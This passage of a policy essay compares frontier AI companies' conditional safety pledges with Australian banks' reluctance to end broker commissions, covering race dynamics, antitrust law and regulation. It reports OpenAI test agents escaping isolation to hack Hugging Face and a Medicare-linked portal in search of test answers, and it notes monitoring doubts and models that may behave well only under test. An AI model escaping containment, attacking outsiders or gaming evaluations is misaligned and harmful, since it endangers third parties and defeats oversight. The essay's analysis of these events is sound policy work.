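Some of the reasons Anthropic gave had little to do with rivals. The danger levels had proved hard to measure. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. Laboratory trials might have settled the question, but newer models had appeared by the time they finished. The highest levels also required security that no company could achieve by itself. Anthropic cited a report by RAND,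 an American research institute, which found that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". A company that kept the old promise might therefore have had to stop for years even without competitors.

Anthropic could have kept its promise in name by defining the higher levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them. It said it decided against this because doing so would have undermined the intended spirit of the policy. Dropping the promise openly was more honest, since outsiders could at least see what had changed.

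The rest of Anthropic's argument is about first-mover disadvantage. The company complained that governments had moved slowly and that politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. It wrote that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It also thought that a careful company that fell behind could no longer do useful safety work. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

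Yet the company also wrote that "this situation has not yet arisen". It had neither paused and lost ground nor seen a reckless rival overtake it. Comyn likewise abandoned his flat fee before any broker could leave him. A firm that retreats in advance may be right about what would have happened, but it gets no evidence that it was.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic replaced the old promise with several conditional commitments. The strongest apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI research done by AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress.

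Anthropic promises to delay development and release if it has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it instead has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it promises to delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic also makes a weaker promise to copy a rival's better safeguard if doing so is no more burdensome than it was for the rival, though it would not necessarily delay anything for this.

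None of this obliges the company to wait when a close competitor is careless, which is the case that worries people most and may also be the most common. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that nobody is about to catch up. Because the second promise requires strong evidence about *every* competitor, a single careless company releases all the others from it, much as one small lender could have spoiled an agreement among banks by continuing to pay commission.

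Anthropic added in April 2026 that it "would strongly consider pausing" in situations these promises do not cover. That leaves its managers to decide at the time, when the commercial reasons for going ahead will be strongest.

The new policy contains one requirement that Australian bankers never faced. Anthropic may justify going ahead with a risky model partly by arguing that rivals pose similar risks, but it must then publish what it knows about their safeguards, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and list what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major part, both the board and a separate oversight trust have to approve. Narev's case for an industry-wide rule on broker pay stayed confidential until the royal commission revealed it. Anthropic has to publish its justification while outsiders can still challenge it, though it may redact parts of the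 report.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote

OpenAI addressed the possibility of careless rivals almost a year before Anthropic did. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, its April 2025 announcement of a revised safety framework, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), a news report from that week, quotes the conditions. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed and say publicly that it was making an adjustment. It would also check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and would keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". OpenAI did not specify the comparison, but it presumably meant more protective than the rival's safeguards.

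Fortune (2025) listed the clause among the parts of the new framework that drew criticism. When OpenAI later published a separate document on its legal duties, it said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

The table shows how the two companies' written rules would work in different situations.

| Situation | Anthropic, for "highly capable" models | OpenAI |
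|---|---|---|
| The company is clearly ahead | Delays until the risk is contained or the lead is gone | Keeps its own requirements |
| Every close rival has strong safeguards | Delays until it at least matches them | Keeps its own requirements |
| One close rival lacks safeguards | Does not promise to delay, but would consider it | May loosen its requirements once the rival has released a high-risk model |

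OpenAI keeps its requirements unless a rival does something that everyone can see, so they stay in force even when OpenAI can't find out what its rivals are doing. Anthropic takes on the stricter standard only when it has good evidence about its rivals, and it admits that it often won't have enough information to tell. Without that evidence the stricter standard never takes effect, so in this respect OpenAI's clause is the stronger promise. It also resembles the threat banks could have used to hold one another to a flat fee, because a company that skimps on safety invites the others to do the same.

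This doesn't make OpenAI the safer company. Anthropic also lists safeguards that it plans to maintain whatever others do, and OpenAI can amend its requirements for reasons unrelated to rivals. OpenAI's clause applies only when a rival releases a system, so a rival that used a dangerous model only internally would not trigger it.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has been vaguer. In February 2025 it wrote that its adoption of the protocols in its framework "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It did not specify which protocols, how many organisations had to adopt them, or who would judge. The framework's third version, from September 2025, calls AI safety a global public good and its measures "most effective when adopted by industry as a whole", as quoted in the summary *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks*. In economics,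 a public good benefits everyone whether or not they helped to pay for it, so each has a reason to let others pay. This describes the problem fairly, but outsiders cannot tell from it what Google will do.

Google DeepMind updated the framework again in April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent assessment, found that the framework had improved overall and had a stricter security standard, but still relied on the company's own judgement, with "limited external accountability".

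### Slowing down if others do

Semafor reported in connection with the February rewrite that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently made the same argument in public, suggesting that no single company could slow down without regulators getting involved. Comyn had likewise told Narev that making borrowers pay their brokers would require legislation.

By September, Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that summer a large group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task. He also gave a reason unrelated to competitors for not having supported a pause in 2023. He argued that the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, so the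 extra time would have been wasted.

In the first step of his plan, Anthropic would act alone, giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. In the third, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. He warned that some forms of coordination between companies were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Australian banks had the same difficulty with competition law when they discussed broker pay.

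Amodei said a coordinated slowdown would let developers do their safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States’ lead in AI". A common rule would likewise have protected Commonwealth Bank's competitive position, but it would also have saved the bank $197 million. Amodei's proposal is similarly ambiguous, because it could serve safety, Anthropic's commercial interests, or both. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that applies to every developer benefits the leading company, whether or not its chief executive is sincere.

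Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, both responded favourably to the essay, according to Karpf. Given their support, the leading companies may be in an assurance game, in which each would gladly slow down if it were sure the others would too. Such support is weak evidence, though, because a company can voice it without acting on it, as Westpac did when it spoke in favour of ending flex commissions while still paying them.

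Comyn thought that if his bank moved alone, it would lose business and borrowers would be no better off. Anthropic went further, arguing that a pause by a responsible company could leave the world less safe. That conclusion assumes that the company's presence among the leaders makes other developers safer and that its pause would not slow them down.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that a precaution is workable and others adopt it to compete for staff, customers and good publicity. He tells new recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to mention it to the companies they turned down. Those companies then take more interest in it "almost without fail", he writes. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks like Anthropic's within months, and others followed, though companies also promised governments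 at a 2024 summit in Seoul that they would publish such policies.

Competition for researchers may well reward safety more than competition for mortgage brokers rewarded fair pay, because brokers gained from the harmful commissions, while researchers who worry about AI gain nothing from careless work. But the evidence is Amodei's own recollection. In the commentary *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

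The second assumption is weaker. Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". If a leading company speeds up its rivals, its stopping should slow them somewhat, because they would have less to copy and less reason to hurry. Mowshowitz's main objection is similar. He argues that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and he considers even its best precautions badly inadequate. The 2026 policy mentions that a careful company would fall behind if it paused, but not that its pause might also slow its rivals.

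The evidence also differs, because Comyn and Narev discussed their fears in private emails, whereas Anthropic's reasons come from documents it wrote for the public. Those reasons may be sincere, but nobody has compelled an AI company, as Hayne compelled the banks, to hand over the private discussions behind its safety policy.

### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, a group led by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement says that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first". It accuses the company of using its safety reputation to attract investors and staff even as it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation", and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people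 had signed by 24 November, according to the Center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

The accusation about pledges is mostly right, except for the word "quietly". Anthropic gave up its strongest promise, but it published a long explanation the same day and has kept a public log of every revision. The narrowing of its security standard in May 2025 was closer to quiet, since Anthropic recorded it in a technical note that few people outside the field would have read.

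It is harder to argue that the regulation Amodei proposes is entirely self-serving. In his November essay, he proposed that American states should mostly remain free to pass stricter laws than the federal government, and that obeying AI legislation should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, who is otherwise critical, strongly agreed with both positions. A company that wanted only to protect itself would have asked for the opposite. The charge fits the proposed speed limit better, because a leading company can benefit from it.

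The signatories are an unusually mixed group. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, reported that they included Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI development. Nate Soares, who heads an institute that has long warned about superintelligence, also signed. Both can agree that Anthropic is not what it seems, but they probably disagree about what it should do instead. Some signatories run AI companies of their own, which may make their motives suspect. Mortgage brokers were just as suspicious of Comyn's motives, and Hayne's answer was to judge the arguments on their merits, which applies here too.

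Other critics object to which risks Anthropic chose to focus on. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, published after the February rewrite, the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, argued that Anthropic had from the start paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to the harm that chatbots already do, including through ordinary errors. She said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety". If she is right, the original promise to pause covered the wrong risks, and a company could keep it while its products harmed people every day.

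### How outsiders have graded them

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI, has reviewers grade the leading companies on safety. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave three companies failing grades: xAI of the United States, DeepSeek of China and Mistral of France, which came last. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. OpenAI led the risk assessment category because it ran a wider range of tests and worked with more outside testers.

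The companies that failed matter more than the leaders to anyone relying on a conditional commitment. If the reviewers are right, Anthropic can hardly claim strong evidence that all its competitors are careful, at least if any of those three is close to building a highly capable model.

Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that publish their models for anyone to download. It told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that its customers can add safety controls to suit their needs, and that it saw a danger in a handful of companies deciding behind closed doors what is safe for everyone. This is partly a dispute about what safety means, which no grade can settle. The institute is also not a neutral judge, because its chair, Max Tegmark, and chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, signed the statement against Anthropic in November.

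The index also records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their models, then gradually dropped the bans one after another between 2024 and 2026. The reviewers found that all four, along with xAI and Mistral, were seeking defence contracts. Companies that watch their rivals closely might be expected to behave like this, since a ban is a bigger disadvantage when a competitor is willing to take the contract. But governments were also eager customers, and each company might have dropped its ban even if the others had not.

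In October 2026, METR published an outside review of Anthropic's conclusion that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophe from its models pursuing goals their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the conclusion was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It judged the evidence far from adequate to confidently rule out such goals, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

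Anthropic discloses some embarrassing incidents. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the company's August report, with sections on an occasion when unmonitored AI agents had access to sensitive resources and on a production run that trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour. The chemical companies reported nothing comparable about themselves in the 1990s. But Anthropic still judges its own work, because its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether each assessment is adequate.

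### What Anthropic has held back

Anthropic has also restrained itself in ways that no written promise required. In the clearest case, it delayed its next model by putting off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the central passage of Amodei's November essay. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developers and users intend. Amodei wrote that no accident had prompted the decision.

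News reports differed on whether Anthropic had delayed training or release. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) and *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reported a delay in training, while *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. A company that delays training gives up some of its position in the race, but one that delays only a release still has the model and can use it for its own research.

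Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" for companies that are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead was three months, it risked losing about half of that lead. He put the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months, so the delay would use up roughly an eighth to a quarter of it.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others. The company might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

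Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened, a paper gain of some US$100 billion at the share sale's valuation of US$1.5 trillion. Investors may have been reacting instead to weekend rumours that the company had found new ways to break encryption. A morning's trading also doesn't show whether customers will leave in a year's time, when a rival's model may be better. Still, critics complain that Anthropic uses its safety reputation to attract investors, which implies that the reputation is worth money. If so, the first-mover disadvantage is smaller than the company's policy suggests.

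Anthropic made this decision alone, nine months after writing that it could not commit to the strongest precautions unilaterally. The two positions are consistent, because a company can choose to wait six weeks without promising to wait as long as necessary, and it can stop waiting at any time. Under the 2023 policy, outsiders could at least have asked whether the safeguards met a published standard, but in January only Anthropic will decide whether it has done enough.

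The essay also gives a rough measure of how much further Anthropic would go if others had to follow. Amodei wants a law requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. In the meantime, Anthropic will try waiting 14 days on its own, about a sixth to a quarter of the wait he wants for everyone. Comyn was not prepared to act alone at all, although he had less room to experiment, since a bank cannot easily cut its commissions for only two weeks as a trial.

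The outside evaluators are a more lasting step. Anthropic offered in September to let them work inside the company, and had begun to do so by the end of November. The arrangement resembles INPO, whose inspectors visit nuclear plants, and Amodei compared it to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Karpf (2026) objected in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. The history of INPO supports him, and ASIC's record suggests that even a regulator with legal powers achieves little if it prefers to negotiate. The evaluators can report what they find, but the company decides what to do about it. By the end of November the White House had also called for similar steps across the industry, so a company that accepted evaluators that month was no longer taking on something its rivals could expect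 to avoid.

Some earlier restraint is harder to interpret. In spring 2026, before the government stepped in, Anthropic chose to limit the release of a model called Mythos, giving up whatever it would have earned by selling access to everyone. In June the American authorities forced it to withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) traces the company's six months before that shutdown. A customer who could not use a model would have had trouble telling whether Anthropic had chosen to withhold it or had been ordered to.

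## Where the comparison with AI developers holds and where it fails

The bankers' case for a common rule comes down to four premises:

1. The firm knows that the practice does harm.
2. If the firm stopped alone, it would lose business.
3. Its rivals would not follow.
4. A rule that bound every firm would end the practice without that loss.

If all four are true, a firm that cares mainly about profit will probably keep the practice until someone makes the rule, even if its managers dislike it. Commonwealth Bank had good evidence of harm and a plausible fear of losing brokers, but it could only guess what its rivals would do. AI developers make much the same argument, but the evidence differs at every step.

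### Knowing that the practice does harm

Commonwealth Bank could compare five years of its home loans from brokers with those from its branches. Any harm from a single loan was small, but there were enough loans to study. Developers have no such data on the harms people fear most from AI, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or permanently escapes human control, because those harms have not happened. Developers estimate these risks from tests, from how models behave in artificial situations and from argument, and well-informed people disagree about the results. A manager who wants to carry on can therefore sincerely doubt the danger. But waiting for better data makes little sense if the first case could be a catastrophe.

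Some smaller harms have already happened. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with little human direction, got into a web portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health system. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for roughly two and a half days in July. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in what was meant to be an isolated environment. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for answers to the test. It also found that they had reached five customer datasets.

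California's attorney general says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Commonwealth Bank knew that its commissions hurt borrowers, and if the attorney general is right, OpenAI knows at least as well that its testing methods can endanger outsiders. Measuring the harm from commissions meant adjusting for borrowers' age and income, whereas the agents' break-in at Hugging Face is evident without any statistical adjustment.

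It is harder to say which practice an AI developer should give up. A bank could drop a commission and still sell the same loans, just as a developer can isolate its tests better and still sell the same model. But if the danger lies in what the model can do, the developer can't remove it without giving up something customers want. Agents that can break into computers can also help to protect them. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* reports that Tony Burke, Australia's cyber security minister, wants organisations to keep using AI "to find vulnerabilities before others do". The bankers' argument therefore applies more easily to particular shortcuts in testing and security than to building more capable models as a whole.

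### Losing business by stopping alone

Brokers could punish a bank by sending their next loan to a competitor. Some of an AI developer's customers can switch almost as fast. A software company that uses a model over the internet can often change to a competitor's by editing a little code, and it will soon notice which model performs better.

Ordinary users are probably slower to leave. The Australian Treasury's *Competition policy for invisible agents* (2026), a speech by a government minister, cites an estimate that ChatGPT has three quarters of the chatbot market. The minister expected people to become reluctant to leave a model that knows a lot about them, and thought a slightly weaker model built into every browser might beat a better one that people have to look for. These habits would protect a developer that held back a new model for a few months. A longer delay could do the developer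 more harm, because the leading model attracts more users and their feedback helps improve it.

In June 2026 the American government made Anthropic withdraw its two most powerful models, as Lee (2026) recounts in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*. Karpf judged that Anthropic was still winning the race that September, which suggests that a developer can survive a short absence. But customers knew that the government had ordered the withdrawal, and OpenAI soon had to restrict its own new model. A company that stopped voluntarily, with no date for its return, might lose more.

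Losing staff could be a bigger worry for a developer than it was for a bank. Commonwealth Bank had no reason to think its best people would resign if it introduced a flat fee. The minister cited press estimates that only several hundred people in the world may have the specialised skills needed to develop frontier models. Some of them might prefer a cautious employer, but others want to work on the most capable models and would leave a company that stopped building them.

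Investors reacted well to Anthropic's six-week delay, or at least did not punish it, but a long pause would test them more. While a bank that loses a loan saves the broker's commission, a developer that stops training still has to pay for its data centres, although it can use them to serve existing customers.

Competition might also make developers more careful. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, argues that pressure to release new models has given companies strong reasons to build better alignment tools. His main evidence comes from Petri, an automated auditor that runs a model through long, realistic scenarios designed to provoke deception, sabotage, flattery and other bad behaviour. A separate model then scores the results. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, said this had given researchers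 their first "alignment metric to hill-climb on", a score they can improve step by step. Misbehaviour on these tests fell sharply during 2025 even as models became more capable, and Rinehart reports significant progress at Google and OpenAI as well as Anthropic.

Rinehart excludes xAI, calling it "a different story altogether". But xAI competes in the same market, so if competition were enough to produce the improvement, xAI should have improved too. The test scores also cover only the behaviour the auditor manages to provoke. Training models to improve the score may produce ones that behave well mainly when they appear to be under test.

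Customers can reward only the safety they can see. If an AI assistant invents figures or falsely reports that it has finished a job, users will eventually notice, so developers have good reason to fix this. But users can't tell how well a developer protects its model from thieves, and they lose nothing when its agents attack somebody else. Hugging Face, the victim of OpenAI's test, could not have prevented the attack by buying from another company. Some customers may even prefer a model with weaker safeguards because it refuses fewer requests, much as drivers in New York preferred garages that passed their cars.

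Competition can therefore improve how a model treats its user while doing little for everyone else. Rinehart's evidence from 2025 and the attacks of the following summer are both consistent with this. Rinehart also cautioned that the trend might not continue after the next large jump in capability.

### Whether rivals would follow

Few companies can afford the chips and staff needed to train a frontier model, so acting together should be easier for them than for the dozens of lenders competing for Australian brokers. Other developers also quickly copied Anthropic's safety framework, though publishing a policy costs much less than delaying a product.

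American AI developers also face competition from abroad. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that American limits on releasing and exporting models could help Chinese companies win foreign customers. Commonwealth Bank did not have this problem, because foreign banks need an Australian licence to offer home loans in Australia. But Chinese competition is a weaker argument against a short pause than a long one. If American models are 6 to 12 months ahead, as Amodei estimates, the American companies could all wait three months and still be ahead. Chinese competition is also hardly a reason not to report accidents.

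Other rivals publish their models' *weights*, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model. A bank that refused to join its rivals in dropping a commission could change its mind a year later, but a developer that has released dangerous weights can't take them back. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists safeguards for such "irreversible release" among the gaps in Britain's rules.

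A careful company can still do some good alone. If OpenAI isolates its tests properly, its agents will attack fewer outsiders, whatever DeepSeek does. Similarly, a flat fee would have helped the borrowers who stayed with Commonwealth Bank. But a single careless developer might cause a worldwide catastrophe, so whether rivals follow matters much more for the gravest risks.

### Agreeing on a pause

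Rivals that won't follow one another might still agree to stop together, but competition law makes this risky. The US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise between competitors to delay their products could look like a plan to restrict supply, for which good intentions are a poor defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court ruled that they could not justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself was harmful. Developers who defended a joint pause by saying that competition was making AI dangerous would be making a similar argument.

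Courts and regulators are rightly wary of agreements between competitors to slow down a technology, because companies may make them to avoid expense as well as danger. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay devices that reduce pollution, and the case ended in a settlement.

AI developers still have some room to cooperate. They can more easily defend sharing information about dangerous behaviour, or developing common tests, than setting a joint release date or a limit on computing power. They can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a plan, but a favourable answer doesn't stop customers or state governments from suing. The Australian banks could have asked the ACCC to authorise a deal on broker pay. American developers have no general equivalent, so they have a better legal reason than the banks did for asking the government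 to act. If a law imposed the pause, each company could comply without an agreement with its rivals.

### Higher stakes

A worldwide disaster would also harm the people who run AI companies and their families. This gives them a reason for caution that the bankers lacked, since bankers did not lose their own homes when a broker talked a customer into too large a loan. In the race models, though, teams sometimes cut corners even when a disaster would hurt them all, because each team counts only its own loss. Self-preservation also does little to prevent harms that fall on outsiders, like the break-in at Hugging Face.

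Leading may also be worth far more to an AI company than to a bank. Commonwealth Bank could have gained or lost some market share, whereas an AI company whose models speed up its own research might extend its lead until nobody could catch it. The Australian minister feared that AI could develop like internet search, which had many competitors in the late 1990s and now has one dominant company. When the prize is that large, a company gives up more by stopping. The leader would also lose more if an accident led a government to shut it down, so the prize could encourage care in a company that is well ahead and recklessness in one that is slightly behind.

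Banks could at least repay the people they had overcharged, though late and incompletely, but money can't compensate people killed in an AI disaster. A company also can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of damages stops growing once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt it. A developer worth US$1.5 trillion would lose no more from a US$20 trillion disaster than from a US$2 trillion one.

This limits another of Rinehart's arguments. He draws on Aaron Wildavsky's book *Searching for Safety*, which holds that people often learn what is safe only by trying things, so building the ability to recover from harm is better than trying to predict all of it. On this view, stopping because the next step might be dangerous gives up the knowledge needed to manage the danger. This is good advice for a bank, which could have tried a flat fee and reversed it if borrowers suffered. It also suits AI incidents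 from which everyone recovers, and OpenAI did tighten its isolation and monitoring after July. But it does not help with a mistake that leaves nobody able to recover. A pause in building stronger models also need not stop people learning what is safe, because researchers can keep studying existing models.

### Laws that bind every developer

Several governments have made rules for frontier developers or plan to. The table gives the position in early December 2026.

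| Rule | Main duties | Enforcement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union's AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model, report serious incidents | Fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforceable against these developers since August 2026 |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents | Up to US$1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
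| New York's RAISE Act | Much like California's, with incident reports within 72 hours | Up to US$1 million, then US$3 million for repeated violations | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| US federal framework | Give the government early access to new models | No published penalties, but officials have restricted models from two companies | "Voluntary" and unpublished |
| Australia's planned law | Allow independent evaluation, keep models secure, report incidents quickly | "Significant" penalties from a new regulator | Announced in November 2026 |

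California's law mostly makes the companies' own policies enforceable. A large developer can no longer gain an advantage by publishing no safety framework or by ignoring the one it has. But the law doesn't specify how safe a model must be, so a company that writes a strict framework can still fall behind one that writes a weak framework and follows it. The 2020 law on broker pay had a similar limit, because it mostly enforced what lenders had already agreed to.

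The European law goes further, because the European Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and fine it for refusing. However, the law's duties apply to models that a company puts on the European market, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face included experimental models being tested. California requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The British committee lists internal use, training and containment as gaps, along with the lack of a power to stop a dangerous model.

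The first gap on that list is that nobody has defined the harms and the acceptable level of risk. Compliance with Hayne's proposed ban on broker commissions would have been easy to check. Officials can enforce a deadline for reporting AI incidents almost as easily. They can't readily tell whether a developer has made a model safe enough until somebody decides how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it. Either kind of rule, if the law applied it to all developers, would remove their fear of moving first, but their models might still be dangerous.

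The US government's approach doesn't even reliably remove the fear of moving first. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 proposed a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models and expressly avoided creating a licence. Just Security, a legal publication, argued that the courts would quickly block a permit scheme with no basis in statute. Yet within weeks the government had banned foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the federal ban chaotic. OpenAI then agreed, under pressure, to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to organisations the government had vetted, but said it did not want this to become the long-term default.

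Critics with different politics described the result in similar terms. The Foundation for American Innovation, which generally favours technology companies' freedom to build, called it an involuntary system of preapproval in *What Should Be Done* (2026). The progressive Center for American Progress published *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), which reports that officials finalised the framework in early August but declined to publish it. Lawfare, which covers national security law, also called it de facto licensing in October.

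A developer that can't read the rules can't be sure its rivals face the same ones. Officials who restrict one company at a time may also put it at a disadvantage that a common rule would have prevented, as they did when they took Anthropic's models off the market and left its competitors' on sale. ASIC had foreseen this problem with car loans, so it chose a ban for every lender over action against one. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the government may have been punishing Anthropic for their dispute over military uses of Claude. It also notes that Anthropic accepts the need for a government power to block unsafe models, so the company was objecting to how officials had used that power.

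### Who gains from the rules

Large companies may welcome regulation because small competitors are less able to afford it. The Australian minister warned that "compliance systems can become moats" and that a safety rule could be "a gift to incumbency". This objection is stronger against AI rules than against a flat fee for brokers. A small lender would have needed no extra staff to pay a flat fee, though it would have lost a way of attracting brokers. Independent evaluations and secure computers cost money, and a 30-day wait for approval could ruin a young company but would be easy for an established one to survive.

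Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting smaller firms. California's main duties apply only to frontier developers with more than US$500 million in annual revenue. Training a frontier model also requires spending so much on chips that the cost of a safety evaluation is unlikely to keep a developer out. The objection is harder to answer for companies that publish their models' weights, because they could not comply with a rule requiring them to be able to withdraw a model.

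Australia's Productivity Commission supported new rules for brokers in 2018 but is more cautious about regulating AI. Its inquiry report *Harnessing data and digital technology* recommends using existing laws where possible and making AI-specific rules only as a last resort. It says AI is likely to raise labour productivity by about 4.3 per cent over the next decade, and warns that badly designed regulation could hold AI back. The two positions are compatible because in 2018 the Productivity Commission could identify a particular payment and ask for a ban, while a general law on AI might restrict many useful products along with a few dangerous ones.

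### California's lawsuit

California is now testing how much existing law can do. On 16 November 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. He accuses the company of breaching the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about safety, and of being a public nuisance, which means interfering with rights that a community shares. Bonta said OpenAI's poor security practices made the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

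OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. Hayne rejected this sort of defence from the banks, but it does matter for deterrence. If other developers also lose control of their agents, suing one will change the industry only if the others expect to be sued too. A ruling against OpenAI could create that expectation and so work much like a common rule, though companies would learn what the rule required only after one of them had broken it.

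Bonta wants US$2,500 from each of the two OpenAI entities for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The total would be US$400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI, if the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, but US$5 billion if it counted a million misled users. He also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change how it works. Those demands go beyond the refunds that Hayne thought too weak to deter banks, but it will be hard to calculate how much profit a company makes from a careless test.

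A company can reduce its exposure to a claim of deception by promising less about safety. California's law on published frameworks partly prevents this by requiring large developers to make some promises. Lawsuits are also slow. Westpac's car-loan borrowers waited five years for a settlement, while AI developers release new models several times a year.

### Rules across borders, and Australia's inquiries

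ASIC could set rules for every lender that paid a flex commission because it regulated those companies and they were lending to Australians. Australia has much less power over AI companies. The minister called the country "a user economy in AI more than a frontier-model economy", meaning it mostly uses models built elsewhere. A national regulator can set conditions for selling a model in its own market, as the European Union does, but it can't easily control how a foreign company trains one. The OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian portal could also have done so even if OpenAI had no customers in Australia.

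The government learned of that June breach only when OpenAI reported it in September. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said it had done little damage but called the delay in reporting "completely unacceptable". In 2025 Australia had dropped plans for a dedicated AI law and relied on existing laws and voluntary standards, but by July 2026 it was already changing course. Kimberlee Weatherall, an AI governance specialist at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that "merely aspiration and voluntary standards aren't doing a lot" (*Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*).

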